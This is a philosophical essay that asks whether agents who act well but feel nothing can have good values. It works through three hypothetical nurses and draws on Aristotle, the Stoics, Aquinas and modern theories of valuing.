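# Whether agents with good conduct but no feelings can have good values

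## What "no feelings" and "good values" can mean

Ethics covers what makes a person good as well as what makes an action right, and many accounts give feelings a role. On a common view, a kind person helps people in trouble, feels sorry for them, and is glad when the trouble ends. But some agents act well, as far as anyone can see, and feel nothing. A few are real people with reduced emotion, others exist only in thought experiments, and recent authors have added computer systems. Whether such agents can have good values, or can only behave as if they had them, is a question for both ethics and metaethics, the study of what moral claims and attitudes are.

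Three hypothetical nurses work on the same ward. Each answers every call, tells patients the truth and reports her own errors, and none feels anything while doing so or afterwards. Nurse A does this because she wants the bonus the hospital pays for a clean record. Nurse B does it because the patients' good counts for her as a reason. If asked why she checked a drip at four in the morning, she would truthfully answer that the patient needed it. Nurse C has a set of fixed responses. She goes when a bell rings and gives the true answer when a patient asks a question, but no aim of hers, selfish or otherwise, explains why. An inspector could watch the ward for a year without finding any difference in the nurses' conduct.

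People who disagree about whether these nurses have good values may be answering different questions, because "no feelings" and "good values" each have several meanings.

### Dispositions and passing episodes

The nurses act alike, but in some situations they would act differently. Philosophers describe such differences in terms of dispositions, which are standing tendencies to act, think or feel in certain ways under certain conditions. In their stock example, a lump of sugar in a dry bowl is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the general form, the "simple conditional analysis": an object is disposed to do M when C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. The "would" is essential. An early rule by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap covered only things that someone had put in water, so it left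 open whether the sugar in the bowl was soluble.

People have dispositions too. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, give the example of Tom, whose disposition to fetch his children from school leads him to drive there when lessons end at two o'clock on a weekday. All three nurses on the ward have a disposition to tell the truth when a patient asks and the bonus scheme is running. If the hospital ended the scheme and a lie would save an hour's paperwork, nurse A would lie but nurse B would not, because she would still have her reason to tell the truth. Nurse C's behaviour would depend on which situations her fixed responses cover, and she might answer an unfamiliar kind of question falsely or not at all.

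The simple conditional has well-known counterexamples, and two of them have a bearing on character. A fragile glass in thick packing would not break if someone struck it, yet it still seems fragile; the packing masks the disposition. The opposite case, which comes from David Lewis, involves a styrofoam dish and a man who hates styrofoam. The dish is not fragile. But whenever the man hears the sound of a struck styrofoam dish he tears it apart, so this dish would break if struck, and it mimics a disposition that it does not have. Nurse A looks rather like the dish: the bonus scheme stands where the man stands, and one might say that she mimics honesty. (The comparison is imperfect, because her wish for the bonus is part of her and the man is no part of the dish.)

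Defenders of the simple conditional, including Sungho Choi, reply that the condition must be stated more fully. The dish is disposed to break when struck within the man's hearing, but not when struck out of it. Similarly, nurse A is disposed to tell the truth when doing so is advantageous, but not otherwise. Jahn and Beck use the simple conditional in this way. It is enough to describe the nurses, as long as one specifies the conditions.

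Emotions can be episodes or dispositions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Alea, who fears dogs. She need not be afraid now, but she would be if a dog were nearby. Someone who "feels nothing" may therefore lack feelings only for a while, or may lack them for life. A surgeon may feel nothing during an operation and weep afterwards. She has the disposition to feel, but operating doesn't trigger it, and nobody would question her values on that account. A disposition is more than a bare capacity, since a man may be able to feel pity but almost never feel it, whatever he sees. The three nurses are a more extreme case because no situation, on or off the ward, makes them feel anything.

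### Four meanings of "no feelings"

An ordinary emotion has several parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) gives the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. She judges the bear dangerous and fixes her attention on it, her heart speeds up, her jaw drops, she has an urge to flee, and the experience is unpleasant. Below, "feeling" means only this last part, the experienced side of an emotion or sensation. Theorists have never agreed on which parts are essential. Some define emotions as conscious experiences, others as evaluations of a situation or as states that motivate action. An agent with only some of these parts can therefore count as emotional on one definition and unemotional on another.

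The most complete absence of feeling is *no experience* of any kind. Philosophers usually call a being conscious when there is something it is like to be that being. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers describes the philosophical zombie, a being as much like a conscious human as possible but without any conscious experience. It could be an exact physical copy of a person or, if that seems impossible, a system that only functions or behaves like one. Chalmers is asking which beings matter morally for their own sake, not whether they have good values, but his imaginary beings are useful for both questions.

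*No affect* means having conscious experience without emotion, pleasure or pain. Chalmers calls such beings philosophical Vulcans. They consciously see, think and act, but they do not eat good food for pleasure or show anger or joy. On his description, they may still have goals, such as advancing science or helping those around them. One objection is that every conscious state carries some affect, which would make Vulcans impossible. Chalmers answers that many mundane perceptions and thoughts seem quite neutral. This is plausible for a glance at a wall but harder to be sure of for a whole life. He knows of no actual human without affect. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no physical pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, comes close to lacking unpleasant affect, but she has plenty of pleasant experiences.

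A third possibility is *unfelt emotion*, a state that has some of an emotion's effects while the person feels nothing. In *Unconscious Emotion* (2004), the psychologists Winkielman and Berridge argued for it using two experiments. Participants judged whether a clearly visible, neutral face was male or female, without consciously seeing a happy, neutral or angry expression that the experimenters had hidden behind it. They were then given a lemon-lime drink and answered questions about their mood either before or after it. Thirsty participants poured and drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, and in the second experiment they were willing to pay about twice as much for the drink, but their reported feelings did not differ. Forgetting cannot explain this, because the effect also appeared in people who rated their feelings straight after seeing the faces.

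Whether to call an unfelt state an emotion is partly a matter of words. William James and Freud both thought that an emotion must be felt, and some psychologists still do. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* sensibly replies that anyone may use "emotion" to mean a conscious feeling, but whether the psychological process always comes with a feeling is a question of fact that no definition can settle.

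Whether affect can be unfelt is less settled than the drink experiments first suggested. Zhang and Winkielman (2026), in *How do Faces Influence Behavior?*, still defend the idea. They cite a study in which direct stimulation of the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, produced bodily signs of emotion in eight people, only one of whom reported fear. But they concede that the hidden faces may have changed how good the drink consciously seemed, even though nobody noticed a change of mood, and that strong claims about unconscious states need careful assessment and replication. The original experiments also concerned only liking and disliking, so they are not evidence that anyone has unfelt compassion or guilt, the emotions one would look for in a nurse.

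Last, people say "she has no feelings" of someone with *muted emotion*, which is emotion that is faint, unrecognised or hidden. Some people have a much narrower range of joy and suffering than others. Some "angrily deny that they are angry", as Winkielman and Berridge write. The Vulcans of *Star Trek* have ordinary emotions that they have learned to control, so they are not Vulcans in Chalmers's sense. Tullmann (2020) uses the example of Jane Austen's Emma, who realises that she has had an emotion she was not conscious of before. The emotion was muted if Emma felt it all along without recognising it, but unfelt if she felt nothing until she discovered it.

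The three nurses feel nothing, so muted emotion does not describe them, though it may well describe most of the real colleagues whom people call unfeeling. Any of the other three meanings could apply, and the choice affects how easy the nurses are to imagine. If nurse B is a philosophical Vulcan, she consciously notices that a patient is thirsty and treats this as a reason to fetch water. If she has no experience at all, some readers will doubt that anything can be a reason *for her*, and will suspect that she is nurse C with more elaborate responses.

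### Four meanings of "good values"

Having good values may mean making correct moral judgements. Nurse A can do this as well as anyone. She may know that patients have a right to the truth, explain why, and teach the hospital's course on the subject, even though she tells the truth for the bonus. Nurse C is harder to assess. She says "lying to patients is wrong" when asked, but if that sentence is another fixed response, it is unclear whether she has judged anything.

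Saying that someone has good values may also mean that she has good motives. A motive is what moves an agent to act and explains the act. Nurse A passed the test of correct judgement but fails this one, because her motive is the bonus. That motive need not be wicked, but it concerns the patients only as a means. Nurse B's motive is the patients' good, if a consideration can move her without any feeling, which some philosophers deny. Nurse C has no motive to assess. Conversely, a devoted colleague who hides a grave diagnosis out of concern for the patient may have an excellent motive but a mistaken view of what she owes him.

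A virtue is a stable good trait of character, such as honesty or courage, so a single act from a good motive is not enough for virtue. If nurse B had acted for her patients' sake on only one night, and for the bonus on all the others, her motive that night would have been good, but we would not call her virtuous. As described, she acts for their sake every night, so she meets the requirement of stability. But Aristotle argued that virtue is a disposition that includes feeling emotions well, and a reader who follows him will hesitate to call a nurse without emotions virtuous.

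The remaining meaning is that she values the right things. Valuing something means caring about it or being committed to it, which is more than judging it valuable. A man may agree that string quartets are a great achievement and never care to hear one. Jahn and Beck find three kinds of disposition in ordinary cases of valuing. Someone who values a romantic partnership will usually make sacrifices for it, give the partner's needs special weight when deciding what to do, and be emotionally vulnerable to the ups and downs of the partner's life. Nurse A clearly values her bonus, and cares about the patients' good only as a way to get it. Nurse B acts for her patients and gives their needs weight, but she has none of the emotional dispositions. Jahn and Beck remark that if valuing consists in such dispositions, one could conclude that an agent who lacks so many of them does not value the thing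 at all. On other theories, valuing is an inner state that underlies the dispositions, and the lack of emotional ones may be less serious.

So a philosopher could consistently say that nurse B judges correctly and has good motives but lacks virtue, and that whether she values her patients' good depends on the theory of valuing. The same philosopher could say that nurse A judges correctly but lacks good motives and virtue, and does not value her patients' good.

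### The two poles of the dispute

Much of the disagreement is between two positions. The first is that reliable good behaviour is enough for good values. Jahn and Beck's epigraph comes from the television series *BoJack Horseman*. BoJack asks a friend whether he is a good person deep down, and she replies that "all you are is just the things that you do". Taken literally, this implies that the three nurses are equally good. A defender of this position may still exclude nurse A, because her conduct would change with the bonus scheme and so isn't reliable. Nurse C is a harder test. We can stipulate that her good responses extend to every situation a nurse will ever meet, and then nothing she does or could do on the ward makes her worse than nurse B.

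The opposite position is that good values require an inner motive of the right kind, and that behaviour is only evidence of that motive. On this view, only Nurse B has good values. The two positions do not correspond to Jahn and Beck's contrast between dispositions and inner states, because the dispositions they list include emotional ones, which a view based on behaviour alone leaves out.

People who agree that good values require a motive still disagree about whether the motive must be felt. If it must, nurse B fails as well, and nobody on the ward has good values. Chalmers considers the objection that his Vulcans care about and value nothing, even if something moves them. He allows that caring could be defined to include affect. But Vulcans judge certain goals important and live accordingly, and he thinks this is at least a sort of valuing.

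People who demand a felt motive may be demanding emotion or conscious experience. A nurse with unfelt compassion, if that is possible, would have the emotion without consciously experiencing it. A Vulcan nurse who consciously recognises that a patient is in need has conscious experience but no emotion. Someone who thinks nurse B falls short has to say which of the two she is missing.

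## Aristotle's argument that virtue is a disposition

The best-known reason for thinking that nurse B falls short comes from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, a treatise on character and happiness from the fourth century BC. Aristotle argues in Book II that virtue is a disposition, not an emotion. The problem for nurse B depends on what kind of disposition he takes virtue to be, since an agent without emotions can presumably have some dispositions, just as a lump of sugar is disposed to dissolve in water.

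### The argument by elimination

In chapter 5 of Book II, Aristotle says that everything in the soul is an emotion, a capacity or a disposition (*pathos*, *dynamis* and *hexis*, which W. D. Ross translates as "passions", "faculties" and "states of character"). The emotions include appetite, anger, fear, confidence, envy, joy, hatred, pity and, in general, feelings accompanied by pleasure or pain. Capacities enable us to feel these emotions, and dispositions are the conditions in which we stand well or badly toward them. For example, we stand badly toward anger if we feel it too violently or too weakly, and well if we feel it moderately. Virtue must be one of the three, so Aristotle can show that it is a disposition by ruling out emotions and capacities.

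Aristotle first argues that virtues and vices cannot be emotions, because we praise people for their virtues and blame them for their vices. Nobody praises a man simply for being afraid or blames him simply for being angry; it depends on how he is afraid or angry. Envy looks like a counterexample, since it seems bad however one feels it, and Aristotle himself says in the next chapter that its name implies badness. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who built much of his ethics on Aristotle's, has a reply in *Moral virtue in relation to the passions*, a question in his *Summa Theologiae*. A vice in the strict sense is a habit, and a fit of envy is at most a bad act, so we can blame a man for one afternoon's envy without calling him an envious man. The reply is good, but it relies more on the difference between an episode and a lasting trait than on praise and blame. Aristotle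 has also shown only that virtue is not fear or anger as such. It might still be fear or anger felt in the right way, since he says we praise people for how they feel these emotions.

Aristotle also argues that virtues are not feelings because we become angry or frightened without choosing to, whereas the virtues "are modes of choice or involve choice". Nobody chooses a surge of pity at the scene of an accident, however fitting it is. A man who broods on an insult all week has some say in his anger, but only because he chooses to brood and the anger follows.

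Aristotle also points out that we say fear or pity *moves* someone, but that a virtue *disposes* her in a certain way. Arguments from usage are weak by themselves, but this one reflects a real difference between something that happens to a person and a condition she is in. Aristotle supports it better in Book I, where he remarks that a person can apparently possess virtue while asleep. An honest woman is still honest while she sleeps, when she is not angry, afraid, or glad. But Alea's fear of dogs also lasts through the night, because it is a standing tendency to be afraid. So these arguments rule out that virtues are emotional episodes, but not that they are emotional dispositions. This is consistent with Aristotle's view that a virtue is partly a disposition of that kind.

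Aristotle again appeals to praise and blame to argue that virtues are not capacities. We do not call people good or bad merely for being able to feel. That seems right, since two brothers may be equally capable of anger while one is good-tempered and the other a bully, so the capacity cannot explain the difference. Aristotle also argues that we have our capacities by nature, but that nature makes nobody good or bad. He supports this at the start of Book II with the example of a stone, which falls by nature, and nobody could train it to rise by throwing it up ten thousand times. If nature fixed our characters, habit could not form them, and plainly it does. The general claim that habit cannot change what is natural is false, since many left-handed children have learned to write with the right hand. But the example of the brothers shows that virtue is not a capacity without relying on that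 claim.

None of this shows that someone can be virtuous without the capacity to feel. We don't praise people for being able to feel pity, but saying that a man is incapable of pity is a serious criticism, even if people who say it often mean only that he never feels any. This is what we would expect if the capacity were necessary for a good character but not sufficient. Aristotle seems to agree, because he says in the passage about the stone that nature makes us able to receive the virtues and habit completes them. These habits include habits of feeling. People become brave or cowardly by getting used to feeling confidence or fear in danger, and a nurse who had never felt either could not have become brave in that way.

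### Is the list complete?

Aristotle's argument by elimination depends on its list of candidates being complete, but the list omits thoughts, perceptions, decisions, actions and knowledge. The Stoics, a school that Zeno of Citium founded around 300 BC, held that virtue *is* a kind of knowledge, as Reed explains in *The objects of Stoic εὐπάθειαι* (2017).

Aristotle has a partial defence. At the end of Book I he divides the virtues into intellectual ones, such as wisdom, and moral ones, such as generosity and temperance (moderation in bodily pleasures). The moral virtues belong to a part of the soul that desires things and can listen to reason, as a son listens to his father. If the list covers only that part, it seems much more plausible, because it is hard to think of a fourth possibility besides something happening there, being able to happen, or tending to happen in a certain way.

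Aristotle also leaves out a narrower case that matters more for the nurses, a settled tendency to choose the right action whatever one feels or fails to feel. This would be a disposition in the ordinary sense, but it does not fit his definition. In chapter 5 he defines dispositions by the emotions alone, although two chapters earlier he had said that the virtues are concerned with actions as well as emotions. He gives no argument against counting such a tendency as a virtue.

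### Good dispositions toward missing emotions

It is tempting to argue that virtue is a disposition and not a feeling, so an agent without feelings can have it. But good posture is not a spine either, and nothing without a spine has good posture. A virtue, as chapter 5 defines it, is a good way of standing toward anger, fear, pity and the rest. An agent who never has these emotions seems to have nothing to be well disposed toward. (Recent authors have turned the same definition against the idea of virtuous machines.)

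Such an agent may stand badly toward the emotions because she feels them too weakly, but only if she is able to feel them. Aristotle says that a man who shuns every pleasure becomes "in a way insensible", and that a man who fears nothing and goes to meet every danger becomes rash. If the nurses can feel anger and never do, even when a porter strikes a patient, they have a fault of this sort. But if they cannot feel anger at all, it is odd to say that they feel too little of it. They would then stand neither well nor badly toward anger, and their lack of moral virtue would not be a vice.

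It is less clear whether Aristotle's account allows for unfelt emotion. He holds that all emotions involve pleasure or pain, so a nurse with unfelt compassion would have compassion in his sense only if pleasure and pain can also be unfelt.

### Acting as a just person acts

The chapter before the definition is much more favorable to nurse B. Having said that people become just by doing just acts, Aristotle considers the objection that anyone who does just acts must already be just. He replies that a man may write a grammatical sentence by chance, or because someone else told him what to write, and that he is a grammarian only if the sentence comes from his own knowledge of grammar. Virtue requires more than craft does, because a craftsman's product need only be good in itself, while a person acts justly only if she knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a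 firm and unchangeable character. Aristotle says that knowledge matters little for virtue and that the other two conditions are all-important.

Feeling is not among the conditions. Nurse A fails them because she chooses honest acts for the bonus. Nurse C fails them because she gives true answers without choosing anything, like the man in the example who writes a correct sentence from dictation. Her responses are firm, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle* describes a *hexis* as an active condition that a person holds in order to choose knowingly, not a mindless routine. It traces the reading of Aristotelian virtue as good habit, on which Nurse C might pass, to imprecise translation. Nurse B seems to meet every condition. She knows that the patient is thirsty, brings water only for that reason, and would do the same on any night.

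Nurse B could still fail the requirement of a firm character, if a character has to be a disposition as chapter 5 defines it. She does less well on another test in Book II, where Aristotle tells his readers to take the pleasure or pain that follows an act as a sign of character. The man who abstains from bodily pleasures and delights in abstaining is temperate, and the man who is annoyed at having to abstain is self-indulgent. Nurse B is neither delighted nor annoyed. Courage is easier for her, because the brave man stands his ground and delights in it "or at least is not pained", so a nurse who walks calmly into a burning ward to fetch a patient passes.

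Someone may have a trait without showing the usual sign of it. Aristotle's other remarks are harder to dismiss. He mentions people who define the virtues as states of "impassivity and rest", and he rejects the definition because they don't specify which pleasures and pains, when, and in what manner. He also thinks that people become bad by pursuing pleasures they ought to leave alone and avoiding pains they ought to bear. But nurse B has no pleasures that could tempt her to act badly, so if the purpose of training people's pleasures is to keep them from going wrong, she doesn't need the training.

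### Nothing to overcome

Freedom from bad desires matters in Aristotle's ethics because it separates virtue from continence. A nurse who longs to stay in her chair when the bell rings at four in the morning, but gets up anyway, is continent. In Book VII, Aristotle says that neither the continent nor the temperate person acts against reason for the sake of bodily pleasure, but only the continent person has bad appetites. He still considers continence praiseworthy and close to virtue.

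Nurse B has no wish to stay in the chair. In this she resembles the temperate person, and if virtue were simply right action without inner conflict, she would have it in full. But at the end of Book I Aristotle describes the temperate and the brave more positively. In a continent person the desiring part of the soul obeys reason, whereas in a temperate or brave one it speaks "with the same voice" as reason. Nurse B's desiring part, if she has one, is silent. Nothing in her disagrees with her reason, and nothing agrees with it either. She has no obvious place on Aristotle's scale, which he drew up for people with appetites. (Whether ordinary people also rank the struggling helper below the untroubled one is a question for the experiments on inner conflict described later.)

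### Gods without debts

Aristotle considers agents without human desires in Book X of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he asks what the gods could do. He thinks it would be absurd for them to make contracts, return deposits, run risks because it is noble, or have money to give away. Praising them for temperance would be tasteless, since they have no bad desires. He concludes that only contemplation is left. He says the moral virtues are human because they belong to our composite nature and have to do with our feelings.

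Most of Aristotle's reasons for denying the gods moral virtue do not apply to nurse B. The gods cannot be just or generous because of their circumstances: they have no debts, no deposits and nobody who needs their money. Nurse B keeps the accounts of a drugs cupboard and has a dozen patients with competing claims on her time. Aristotle's claim about our composite nature might exclude her, but he traces only *some* of the virtues to the body, and he ties moral virtue to the emotions "in many ways" without saying that it could never exist apart from them. He also thinks the gods are no worse for lacking moral virtue, since theirs is the happiest life there is. That does little to support nurse B's case, because the gods' happiness lies in contemplation and her work is looking after patients.

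### The Stoic sage

The Stoic ideal, the sage, is free of the passions but still has some feelings, so the Stoics support virtue without emotion less than they seem to. The Greek word for this freedom is *apatheia*, the source of the English "apathy". Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 translation), an ancient collection of philosophers' lives, reports that Zeno defined a passion as an irrational and unnatural movement in the soul, or as impulse in excess. The main kinds are grief, fear, craving and pleasure. Pity is a species of grief, so the sage feels none. He does have three "good feelings": joy, which is rational elation; caution, which is rational avoidance; and wishing, which includes benevolence and affection. The Stoics also used the same word for the bad man who is callous and relentless. Knowing only that a nurse is without passion is therefore not enough to tell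 whether she is virtuous or callous.

Becker argues in *Stoic Emotion* (2004) that Stoic theory requires only that emotions be appropriate, meaning that their implicit beliefs are true and that they are at least consistent with virtue. He rejects the popular picture of the sage as a man almost without affect. He thinks some raw affect will remain in anyone with a human body, and cites the hormone cholecystokinin, which causes anxiety without any threat when it enters the bloodstream directly. Studying philosophy could not prevent that. He also argues that virtue requires emotion, insofar as good rational activity requires psychological health and psychological health requires emotion. But this is a claim about what human beings need to think and choose well, and it would not apply to an agent who could do both without emotion.

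So the sage is not nurse B, though he resembles her in one respect. For the Stoics, virtue is the only good and vice the only evil. Health, money, illness and pain are "indifferents", some of which it is reasonable to prefer to others. Reed argues that the sage's good feelings are about virtue and vice alone. His evidence is that the Stoics list good counterparts to pleasure, craving and fear, but none to grief, which is distress at a present evil. If the sage had good feelings about indifferents, he ought to feel some rational version of distress when he falls ill or loses his money. If his good feelings concern only his own virtue and vice, the lack of a counterpart to grief makes sense, because he never has any vice to be distressed about. No surviving Stoic text settles the matter, but the argument is strong.

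On Reed's reading, a sage has no good feeling about relieving a patient's thirst, because thirst is an indifferent. To explain why the sage would still fetch water, Reed borrows an answer from Tad Brennan, a scholar of Stoicism. Besides passions and good feelings, the Stoics recognised impulses that Brennan calls "selections", which move a person to pursue or avoid indifferents. If that is right, the sage acts much as nurse B does, on a judgement about what the patient needs and with no emotion about the thirst. The sage also rejoices in his own virtue, which nurse B does not, unless joy is only a true judgement that one is virtuous. The Stoics came close to saying this, since Chrysippus, the third head of the school, held that emotions are judgements. But Becker points out that a man can believe he is in mortal danger and have a "flat affect" about it. That is hard to deny, and if believing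 one is in danger is not enough for fear, believing one is virtuous is presumably not enough for joy.

Readers have long found the sage unsettling because the pain of people he loves would not affect him. Reed thinks the problem is worse, because even their vice, which the Stoics consider a real evil, would not affect him. Yet the Stoics also taught that we should draw all of humanity into our innermost circle. Reed doubts that anyone could care about others in this way and have no response when they become bad, and he leaves the conflict unresolved. One can have the same doubt about nurse B, who records a colleague's descent into theft as calmly as a change in a patient's temperature.

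### Aquinas on love and justice without passion

Aquinas, following Augustine, thought that the Stoics and Aristotle's followers disagreed mainly about words. He agreed with the Stoics that perfect virtue is without passions if "passions" means disorderly emotions. But if the word means any movement of the sensitive appetite, the part of the soul whose movements always involve a bodily change, he thought that whether a virtue can exist without passions depends on the virtue.

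Aquinas argues that courage and temperance cannot exist without passions, because they are about the passions. Otherwise virtue would make the sensitive appetite idle, whereas virtue's function is to direct the lower powers to their proper work, as it directs the limbs. Justice can exist without passion, because it is about what Aquinas calls operations, which include dealings such as paying what one owes, and it governs the will, which has no passions in his sense. Aristotle had said that no one is just who does not rejoice in just deeds, and Aquinas accommodates this by placing the joy in the will. As a person's justice becomes more perfect, the joy overflows into the sensitive appetite, so that "the more perfect a virtue is, the more does it cause passion". God and the angels have no sensitive appetite, so their good actions are wholly without passion.

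Aquinas explains how this is possible in an earlier article, *Whether love exists in God*, where he answers the objection that love is a passion and God has no passions. He says that a passion has a material element, which is a bodily change, and a formal element, which is the movement of appetite. In anger, the material element is the heating of the blood around the heart, and the formal element is the desire for revenge. God has no body, so he lacks the material element of every passion. Desire and sorrow do not belong to him even in their formal element, because desire is for a good one lacks and sorrow is about an evil one has. Love and joy imply no such imperfection. To love someone is to will good to them, and God can do that without passion.

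On Aquinas's definition, nurse B loves her patients, because she wills their good for their sake. However, Aquinas describes God's love as bodiless but never suggests that it is joyless, and nurse B, as described, has no joy of any kind. He also says that what is good for a thing depends on its nature. An angel's goodness can be complete without passions, because an angel isn't meant to have them. A human nurse has a sensitive appetite, and if it never responds, her goodness is defective because part of her isn't working as it should.

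### Which virtues could nurse B have?

Courage is a good way of dealing with fear and confidence. Nurse B has no fear, but she may still judge correctly which dangers on the ward to face. She is not rash, because a rash person goes to meet every danger, and she would stay out of a burning ward with nobody in it. But since she has no fear to master or moderate, it would be more accurate to credit her with good judgement about risk than with courage. Similarly, she eats and drinks what her health requires, but she has had no appetite to bring under control. She also lacks pity, which Aquinas accepts as a virtue when it means a habit of pitying reasonably.

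To judge whether she is just, one would ask whether people got what she owed them and whether she gave it for the right reason. She answers calls in order of need, writes up her own errors, and tells a patient that he received the wrong dose because he is entitled to know. One can describe these acts and her reasons for them without mentioning an emotion. Aristotle opens Book V by describing justice as the disposition that makes people act justly and wish for what is just. This is close to the settled tendency toward right action that he left out of his definition in Book II.

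So there is a case for calling nurse B just, but not brave, temperate or compassionate. She is perhaps honest too, since honesty, like justice, is partly a matter of what one owes to others. Nurses A and C are not even just, because A gives people their due for money and C does so for no reason of her own. Aristotle could not easily accept this view of nurse B. He held that anyone who has one moral virtue has them all, because each requires practical wisdom and nobody has practical wisdom without all the virtues. Anyone who calls her just but not brave must either give up that doctrine or show that an agent who has never felt fear or pleasure can still be practically wise.

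## What it takes to value something

A patient's daughter might agree that nurse B is just but still complain that the nurse doesn't really care about her patients. This complaint is about what nurse B values, and whether it is fair depends on what it takes to value something.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler says that he values only a tiny fraction of the activities he considers valuable. Those he considers valuable but does not value include folk dancing, bird-watching and the study of Bulgarian history. Blaiklock (2023), in *Emotional Experience, Imagination, and Our Understanding of Evaluative Concepts*, points out that Scheffler himself thinks highly of bird-watching, and is not merely reporting that others do, but it does not matter to him personally. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, explains that valuing something takes emotion, motivation and time, all of which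 are limited, whereas a person can in principle judge any number of things valuable. Failing to value everything one judges valuable need not be a sign of irrationality or half-heartedness.

Nurse A also judges her patients' good valuable without valuing it. She spends every shift on her patients, so lack of time isn't the reason. Their good matters to her only as a means to the bonus. A theory of valuing should at least explain what she is missing.

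### Beliefs, desires and policies

Some philosophers deny that there is a gap, including Michael Smith, who wrote in 1992 that "valuing is believing valuable". Jahn and Beck report that he took believing something valuable to be believing that we have a normative reason, meaning a consideration that counts in favour of acting in a certain way. On this theory nurse B values her patients' good, but so does nurse A, who believes that a patient's question is a reason to answer truthfully and says so when she teaches the hospital's course. A defender of Smith could reply that nurse A is irrational, because a rational person is moved by the reasons she believes she has. That may be true, but the theory would still imply that she values her patients' good, and it is more natural to say that she doesn't. On Smith's theory, nurse C values her patients' good only if she has beliefs, and her fixed responses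 leave that in doubt.

Smith's theory also risks being circular. Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional theories of value*, proposed that values are the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. On this view, to believe that honesty is valuable is to believe that we would value it under those conditions. If valuing honesty is in turn just believing it valuable, neither idea explains the other. T. M. Scanlon's proposal, that to call something valuable is to claim that others also have reason to value it, has the same problem. Smith avoids the circularity only if he can explain what a normative reason is without mentioning valuing.

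Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it. He requires the second desire in order to exclude cravings. A smoker may badly want a cigarette and wish that she didn't, and it would be strange to say that she values smoking. But the theory gives odd results for the nurses. Suppose nurse A has a low opinion of her own motives and wants to want what nurse B wants. She values her patients' good by Lewis's definition, although she would lie to them if the hospital ended the bonus scheme. Nurse B presumably desires her patients' good, if a desire can exist without feeling (a question for a later section), but she may not desire to have that desire. She would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to patients, because they would go thirsty, but that shows only that she wants to keep the desire as a means of helping them. A nurse absorbed in her work may never think about her own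 desires, and it seems wrong to count this against her.

According to the philosopher of action Michael Bratman, whom Jahn and Beck quote, an agent values something when she desires it and has a policy of treating that desire, in her deliberation, as setting an end that justifies what she does. The deliberation must be of a kind that actually moves her. The smoker has the desire but no such policy. The self-critical nurse A has neither, since her wish to be different never affects what she decides. Nurse B wants her patients to be well, treats this as justifying a walk down the corridor at four in the morning, and acts on it. Most people's policies about their own deliberation are settled practices that they never announced to themselves, so nurse B can have such a policy without having explicitly adopted it. Nurse C does not deliberate. Bratman's account therefore implies, without mentioning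 feelings, what one would expect from the descriptions of the nurses, which is that only nurse B values her patients' good and that nurse A values her bonus.

### Susceptibility to emotion

Scheffler thinks that leaving out feelings is a mistake. He complains that theories of this kind do not recognise emotional vulnerability as an aspect of valuing, and he proposes that someone who values a thing for its own sake meets four conditions:

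1. She believes that it is good, valuable or worthy.
2. She is susceptible to a range of emotions about it, which vary with the situation.
3. She is disposed to experience those emotions as merited or appropriate.
4. She is disposed to treat certain considerations about it as reasons when she decides what to do.

Kubala illustrates the conditions with opera. Someone who values going to the opera believes it is worthwhile, is ecstatic at the end of *Götterdämmerung* and disappointed when bad weather cancels a performance, and gives opera some priority when she plans her week. If she were embarrassed that the third act had made her sad, she would not meet the third condition.

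Nurse B believes that her patients' good is worth pursuing and treats their needs as reasons, so she meets the first and last conditions. She fails the second condition. She also fails the third, because she has no pity to experience as merited, though she may correctly judge that pity would be fitting. Unfelt compassion might help her meet the second condition if "experience" there means only "undergo", but it is hard to see how she could experience an unfelt emotion as appropriate, as the third condition requires.

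Nurses A and C fail as well. On this account, an agent without emotions cannot value anything for its own sake. Even if nurse A were a miser who wanted money for itself and not for what it buys, she would not value it, because she would feel nothing on gaining or losing it. The difference between her and nurse B would then have to be something other than what they value. This counts against the account, because the obvious way to describe the difference is that one values money and the other values her patients.

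In *Valuings as Sentiments* (*Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, 2026), Rossi and Tappolet go further than Scheffler in making valuing a matter of feeling. They argue that to value something is to have a particular sentiment toward it, and they reject accounts that identify valuing with a desire, a second-order desire, a belief, caring, or a combination of these. By a sentiment, philosophers of emotion usually mean a lasting affective state that shows itself in several kinds of emotion. A father who loves his daughter is proud when she does well, frightened when she is late home and sad when she moves away. There are many types of sentiment, so on this theory there are equally many ways of valuing, which is attractive because admiring a surgeon and loving a daughter do seem to be different ways of valuing someone. But unless a sentiment could consist of unfelt emotions, the nurses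 have no sentiments of any type, so on this theory they value nothing.

Blaiklock holds that Scheffler's second condition, susceptibility to emotion, is enough by itself to explain the difference between valuing bird-watching and merely believing it valuable. Scheffler, who merely believes it valuable, isn't excited at the prospect of a rare bird or disappointed to have just missed one. But the fourth condition, which concerns reasons for action, would explain the difference equally well. A rare bird in the next county gives a bird-watcher a reason to get up early, but it gives Scheffler none. Since he lacks both the feelings and the reasons, the example can't show which of the two matters.

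Blaiklock also suggests that emotional engagement can serve as a test of whether someone values something. We doubt a man who says he values being outdoors but shows no interest in leaving the house in fine weather and no distress at always staying in. The example again combines two things, going out and feeling distress, and Nurse B would pass only the part of the test about going out.

The philosophers Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni imagine a creature without any emotions who has learned from watching other people to call the right things shameful or funny. They claim that she has no personal concern for behaving honourably or cultivating her sense of humour, and that any such concerns belong to the people she copies. Blaiklock takes this to mean that she values nothing, and cites the agreement among philosophers and psychologists that our concerns determine which emotions we are disposed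 to have. But even if concerns produce emotional dispositions, it doesn't follow that someone without the dispositions has no concerns, just as a match that doesn't light may still have been struck, in a room without oxygen. The creature's concerns also look borrowed partly because Deonna and Teroni stipulate that she models her judgements on other people's responses. Nurse B, by contrast, brings water because the patient is thirsty, and would do so even if everyone else on the ward thought it a waste of time.

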